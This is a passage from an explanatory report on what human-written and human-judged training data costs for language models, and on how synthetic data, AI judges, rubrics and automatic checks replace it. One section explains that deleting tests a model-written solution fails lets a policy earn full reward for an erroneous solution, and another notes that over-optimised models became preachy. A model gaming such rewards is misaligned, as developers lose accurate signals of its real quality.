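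The two totals don't cover the same companies or the same work. A vendor's revenue comes from all its customers, including Google, whose Gemini models are missing from the compute total. Developers also bought data in 2024 for evaluations and for models other than these six. Zhu and Kang's compute total excludes the cost of building data centres and of all research before the final run, including failed runs and small experiments. These differences all make labelling look more expensive relative to compute. The labelling total leaves out annotators whom developers employ directly, which makes labelling look cheaper, but probably not by enough to cancel the other differences.

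Their growth figure needs even more care. Zhu and Kang report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. If the industry's total was $2 billion that year, 88-fold growth would imply a total of only $23 million in 2023, about what Lambert thinks Meta paid for a single model. Zhu and Kang attribute the result to Mercor, which was then growing extremely fast from almost nothing. They most likely averaged the growth rates of individual companies instead of comparing the totals.

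Zhu and Kang also compare data and compute costs for two individual models. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning used about 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 per sample, human labelling would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the $500,000 spent on compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute. At the same assumed rate, the examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

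Both are estimates of what human work would have cost, and neither shows that anyone paid it. MiniMax's report gives no labelling costs, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. They correctly point out that the data would still cost more than the compute if their prices were ten times too high. The break-even prices are $3.57 per sample for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. A specialist could hardly write and check a hard problem for $3.57, but a developer may pay less by taking problems from existing collections or having a model write them.

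The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that spending on human experts drives much of AI's progress, mainly because companies spend much more on researchers and even more on computation for experiments. Greenblatt thinks progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on people who make or label individual pieces of data.

| | Zhu and Kang | Greenblatt |
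|---|---|---|
| Human data | Vendors' whole revenue | Pay for making or labelling individual records |
| Compute | Final training runs | Experiments as well |
| Researchers | Left out | Included |
| Conclusion | Data cost 3.1 times as much in 2024 | A cap would slow progress by under 25% |

The two positions are compatible, because data can cost more than the final run and much less than everything before it. InstructGPT is a small-scale example, in which labour cost far more than fine-tuning and, at the prices of the time, far less than pretraining.

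Greenblatt separates making data from research into better ways of making it. A researcher who finds a better mixture of web pages for pretraining improves the data without reading many of the pages, and Greenblatt counts that as research. Greenblatt expects AI to speed up data production more than most other work, and credits recent improvements in training environments mainly to better models. Greenblatt thinks most labelling needs decent general judgement more than knowledge the model lacks. Abilities also seem to carry over between subjects. Anthropic doesn't appear to employ many mathematicians or security specialists as labellers, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

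Greenblatt says that direct spending on data is neither very high nor growing very fast, which is hard to reconcile with some market figures. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put annotation spending at roughly $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory, ten times the proposed cap of $100 million. Mercor's half-year revenue of $559 million was 70% higher than its revenue for the whole previous year, though a single vendor can grow by taking business from others. If no model developer had paid Mercor more than $50 million in those six months, it would have needed at least 12 developers as customers. Its biggest customers probably already exceed the cap, unless much of the money buys environments and evaluations that Greenblatt would count separately.

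Spending $1 billion a year on data would not necessarily refute the claim that researchers and experiments cost much more. A laboratory with 1,000 technical staff at $1 million each would spend as much on people as on data, so most of the difference would have to come from experiments. This is plausible because AI companies have large hardware budgets, but those budgets also cover final training runs and serving customers, and developers don't publish the split.

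The 25% is harder to test because it is a judgement about what would happen once companies had adapted to the cap by keeping the most valuable human work, dropping the rest and using models where they could. If progress under the cap ran at 75% of its normal speed, a year's worth would take 16 months. A company racing its competitors might pay another $900 million to avoid that four-month delay. Large budgets could therefore be sensible even if the data has only a modest effect on progress, so they don't show that the data is essential. The tests that Huxiu describes, in which developers train with and without a dataset, would be better evidence than either side has offered, but the companies keep the results private.

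The cap of $100 million a year would hardly limit spending on demonstrations and comparisons alone. The expert version of InstructGPT's budget comes to about $5.9 million with a vendor's margin, so the cap would cover almost 17 such programmes a year. It would also cover Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 at least four times over. If leading laboratories spend $1 billion a year on annotation, either they collect demonstrations and comparisons on a far larger scale than any openly documented project, or they spend most of the money on evaluations, environments and other specialist work.

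## Replacing human writers and judges with models and automatic checks

A model can now do much of this work for a fraction of a cent per record. At the rates Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o in early 2025 ($0.0023 an answer and $0.0011 a comparison), InstructGPT's 13,000 demonstrations would have cost $30 instead of $130,000 in wages. Four rounds of rankings, with each ranking counted as six comparisons, would have cost $871 instead of $660,000. These rates are for school mathematics problems, and longer answers cost more, but at fifty times these rates the total would still be only 6% of the wages.

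### Why human-written answers went first

The simplest way to replace human writers is to send the prompts to a stronger model and train on its answers, as with Alpaca. A company whose model is among the strongest may have no stronger one to copy, but it can use its previous model.

Meta used Llama 2 instead of human writers to produce demonstrations for Llama 3, whose post-training used almost no human-written answers. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for both models, explained why in a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space. For Llama 2, Scialom had an annotation budget of millions of dollars and at first planned to buy 100,000 more demonstrations and a smaller amount of preference data. Within weeks, the model was writing better answers than the annotators on most prompts. When Llama 3 needed demonstrations, Scialom expected new human answers to be worse than Llama 2's.

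Comparisons were still useful, because people can judge answers that are better than any they could write. When asked how much of the improvement came from demonstrations and how much from preference data, Scialom replied "100% to RLHF". In an Interconnects article, Lambert recasts this as a claim that Scialom would spend the whole data budget on preferences.

Both allow exceptions. Scialom said that Llama 2 had needed about 10,000 demonstrations before RLHF could start, and Lambert still sees a need for human answers in difficult new domains. Scialom also described a compromise for programming, in which the annotator corrects the better of the model's two answers if both are badly wrong. This gives the developer a demonstration as well as a comparison.

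### Rejection sampling

A developer can also get demonstrations that are better than a model's average answer without using a stronger model. The method is called *rejection sampling*:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores the answers, or a program tests them.
3. The developer keeps the best answer to each prompt, or every answer that passes the test.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the answers that remain.

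Lambert teaches this as a simple step to take before full reinforcement learning. A reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so choosing the best answer to each prompt is safer than choosing the highest-scoring answers overall. The latter could fill the dataset with whichever kind of prompt happens to score well.

The same selection works on another model's answers. For one set of programming problems, *Olmo 3* used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to write up to 16 solutions to each problem and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

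Keeping only the model's correct solutions favours easy problems. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only 2% of the time, that chance falls to 28%. The problems left without a correct solution are often those for which a good demonstration would be most valuable, and a person still has to write it. Checking only the final result also lets through solutions that reach it by faulty reasoning.

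Imitating a stronger model can also make a model worse. In a trial for Olmo 3, the developers further trained a seven-billion-parameter model, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, on answers from Qwen3 32B. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. The developers suspect that these answers were weaker than the ones their model had already learnt from.

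Some developers include demonstrations in pretraining. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models with 600 million parameters pretrained entirely on synthetic text, including examples of following instructions. They needed neither human-written demonstrations nor a separate fine-tuning stage, and they scored 11 to 17 points higher than models of the same design pretrained on web pages or PDFs and then fine-tuned on about 140,000 demonstrations. Nobody has shown that this works for large models.

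### Constitutional AI and Lee and colleagues' comparison

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022. It replaced human judgements of harmfulness and kept those of helpfulness:

1. A model trained to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful output.
2. The model criticises its answer using a principle drawn at random from a written list, the constitution, and then rewrites it. It does this several times with different principles.
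3. Supervised fine-tuning trains a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning uses its scores.

The reward model's training data contained 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the judgements. Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than earlier RLHF models that were about as helpful. Too much training with AI feedback still led to over-optimisation, in which the models became preachy and added stock reassurances to their answers.

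The constitution serves the same purpose as the instructions given to human labellers. If a developer changes a principle, a model can judge all the pairs again in hours, whereas human labellers would need retraining and weeks of work.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback more directly in a study first released in 2023. A large model from the PaLM 2 family judged pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for the first or second position. The researchers trained one reward model on these judgements and another on human ones, and used each to train a small PaLM 2 policy. People then compared the policies with the SFT model they had started from:

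| Task and measure | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising, preferred to the SFT model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue, preferred to the SFT model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The SFT model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. AI feedback matched human feedback on two tasks and beat it on the third. The judge was much larger than the policy, so part of the gain may have come from passing on a stronger model's abilities. But the method also improved on the SFT model when the judge was no larger than the policy.

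### Human and synthetic comparisons at the same price

Lee and colleagues used the same number of examples for human and AI feedback, so their comparison didn't account for the main advantage of AI feedback, its lower cost. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) held the budget constant instead in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then with DPO on the pairs.

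An eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the conversations and both answers for the synthetic data. Qwen3 32B then judged each pair 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority vote determined the preferred answer. A pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarising, and the 32 votes made up more than 98% of that cost. The researchers estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30, so $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons of helpfulness or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

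Synthetic data produced most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and spending more either didn't help or did harm. When the budget rose to $1,000, the Olmo model's win rate against reference answers fell from 88% to 79%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human comparisons from HelpSteer3 had almost no effect at $1,000, but at $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Human data never matched synthetic data for summarising, where the Llama model won 59% of the time with $13,000 of human data and 72% at its best with synthetic data.

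This is strong evidence for synthetic data on a small budget, but it doesn't show that the AI judge was better than the human judges, because the two datasets also contained different answers. The human comparisons of summaries date from 2020, when models wrote much worse, and the supervised stage trained directly on the preferred summaries. The win rates also came from an AI judge, whose preferences may be closer to those of the AI that labelled the synthetic data.

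Human data was not always good either. One of the human datasets, SHP, infers preferences from the votes that Reddit comments received. Models trained on it performed worse than the base models they started from, probably because jokes and comments seen early also attract votes, and because forum comments don't resemble an assistant's answers.

### Using people where they help most

Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixing the two sources on a $13,000 budget, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. On average, no mixture beat the better source alone. But these mixtures only pooled finished datasets. People can contribute more if their judgements guide the AI judge or if they see only the pairs that are difficult for it.

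*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) takes the first approach. Its dataset has 40 million pairs, 26 million of them curated in two stages that combine human supervision with AI judges guided by people. The resulting reward model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average, and the one with eight billion ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, 26 million comparisons would cost about $265,000 from an AI judge and $34 million from people.

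The second approach sends each pair of responses to either a person or a model for labeling. Miranda and colleagues did this in 2024 with a model that predicted how much a reward model would gain from human labels on particular pairs. Reward models trained on the resulting mix of labels performed better than those trained on human or AI labels alone.

A simpler rule is to send a pair to a person only when the AI judge's votes are close. The developer accepts the verdict if 30 of 32 votes favour one answer, but a person decides if the votes split 17 to 15. For 100,000 pairs at the prices above, AI judging costs about $1,020, and sending the closest 2% to people adds $2,600, which is most of the total. The rule does not catch mistakes the judge makes consistently. If the judge always votes for the longer answer, all 32 votes will agree and no person will see the pair.

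### Written criteria

A model can also check an answer against each criterion in a rubric. The total becomes the answer's reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't need any comparisons. Here is a made-up rubric for InstructGPT's career prompt, applied to the four answers from the first example, in which A gave five workable ideas, B repeated itself, C stopped after three and D gave a sermon:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
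|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives five ideas | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No two ideas repeat each other | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone with a full-time job could start this week | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The rubric makes the standard explicit, so a developer can see why an answer scored badly. But it rewards only what somebody thought to include. This one gives B and C the same score, although the labeller preferred B. A padded version of A would still earn eight points, because no criterion mentions length. A judge that applied the second criterion literally would give D three points, because D is a sermon with no ideas to repeat.

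Rubrics move human work from judging answers to writing criteria, as in Katya's first project at Mercor. The study of legal work showed that they don't always make judgement more reliable. A model may apply the criteria more consistently than a busy lawyer, but it can't make up for badly written ones.

Developers can combine rubrics with comparisons. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. An AI judge scored answers from a pool of models against rubrics, and the developers used the scores to build preference pairs. They then trained the smaller model further on a published charter of principles, an approach similar in spirit to Constitutional AI.

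### Answers a program can check

Verifiable rewards differ by task. For mathematics, Olmo 3's program converts the final answer to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can count as equal. For programming, it runs tests. For precise instructions, such as a word limit, it gives a reward of 1 only if every condition is met.

Training with automatic checks doesn't require demonstrations or comparisons, as R1-Zero showed, but someone has to supply the problems and ways to check the answers. Olmo 3's developers took most of theirs from public collections. Many programming problems had no suitable tests, so the developers had models rewrite each problem, solve it and write tests. They kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed.

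That procedure can delete a valid test. Suppose a solution passes nine tests out of ten and fails the last because it mishandles an empty list. The developers would keep the problem but delete the test that exposed the mistake. The policy could then earn full reward for a solution with the same error.

Problems can also go out of date, as comparisons do, because GRPO gets no training signal from problems the policy always solves. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, the developers had the starting policy attempt each problem eight times and removed those it solved more than five times. As the policy improves, it needs harder problems, but the answers to the old ones remain correct, so nobody has to judge them again.

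Automatic checks can also cause over-optimisation. When the Olmo 3 developers trained only on precise instructions, the model got better at following them but worse at general conversation. Adding rewards from an AI judge prevented this. The method also replaces some labour with computation. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the developers used 20 machines to generate answers and eight to train the model on them.

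### Who did the work in Olmo 3

Few developers document every stage as fully as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3 in late 2025. These are the post-training datasets for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model:

| Stage | Examples | Source of the answers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,253,916 | Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Programs checked about 823,000 |
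| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Qwen3 32B (preferred) and Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | None; the larger model's answer counts as better |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | The policy | Programs for 83,482; an AI judge for 21,387 |

Nobody was paid to compare two answers for any of these stages, but people supplied many of the prompts. At least 76,000 of the supervised fine-tuning prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. About 7,000 of the reinforcement learning prompts came with reference answers that subject experts had written for examinations.

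The version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning was trained on 2,152,112 demonstrations and 259,922 preference pairs. Three older datasets, OpenAssistant, Aya and FLAN, make up 9% of the demonstrations and originally contained answers or labels from people, so probably at most about a tenth of the answers came from people. For reinforcement learning, programs could check answers to 122,000 of the 171,950 prompts, and an AI judge scored the rest.

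Demonstrations and preference data remained separate even after people had stopped making either, and preference training was still useful. In single runs of the smaller reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning alone averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks. Adding reinforcement learning raised the average to 71.9, and adding DPO between the two stages raised it to 74.1.

Synthetic pairs also stayed usable for longer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later model with a different architecture, whose developers reused Olmo 3's demonstrations and preference pairs unchanged for a preliminary chat version. The pairs did not depend on answers from the model being trained, so the developers had no immediate reason to replace them for a new model.

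The researchers did much of the remaining human work. They chose datasets, tried out each candidate model by hand and read large numbers of WildChat prompts. In one set of about 58,000 chat examples, they found 1,284 appearances of a fictional character called Natsuki, and they limited every such character to ten appearances.

### What the cheap data still costs

Training on a model's answers also passes on its habits. The Olmo 3 developers removed examples in which a model named another company as its maker, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. Such traits are easy to search for once noticed, but a factual error that the source model makes consistently is much harder to find.

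AI judges also share some human biases, such as a preference for longer answers. In a fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The developers limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat. The limit made the models' answers shorter and lowered some benchmark scores at first, but the smaller model ended up better after reinforcement learning.

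When the developers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used better models to write the answers, the average score stayed at about 55, the same as with the previous generation's pairs. Most of the new answers were good, so the pairs showed little contrast. The score rose to 57.4 only after the developers made sure to include weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one.

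Relying on another developer's model is also a commercial risk, because its owner can change it, withdraw it or restrict its use. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, partly so that the judge couldn't change during the study. But the price list they relied on has changed and no longer includes the models they used.

Finally, AI judges need to be checked against human judgements. Banerjee and colleagues had two authors judge 50 comparisons for each task, and the AI judge that measured their win rates agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time. The two authors agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summaries. As in a labeller's screening test, 50 comparisons are too few to show whether the judge was better or worse than a second person. The researchers also measured how consistently Qwen3 32B, the judge that had labelled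 the training data, voted, but they didn't compare its votes with human judgements to see whether they were right.

A more precise check with 400 human comparisons would cost $520 at $1.30 each, or $60,000 at the $150 estimated earlier for a comparison by a highly paid attorney. A developer needs a separate check for each kind of task, and a new one whenever the judge changes or the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the last check.
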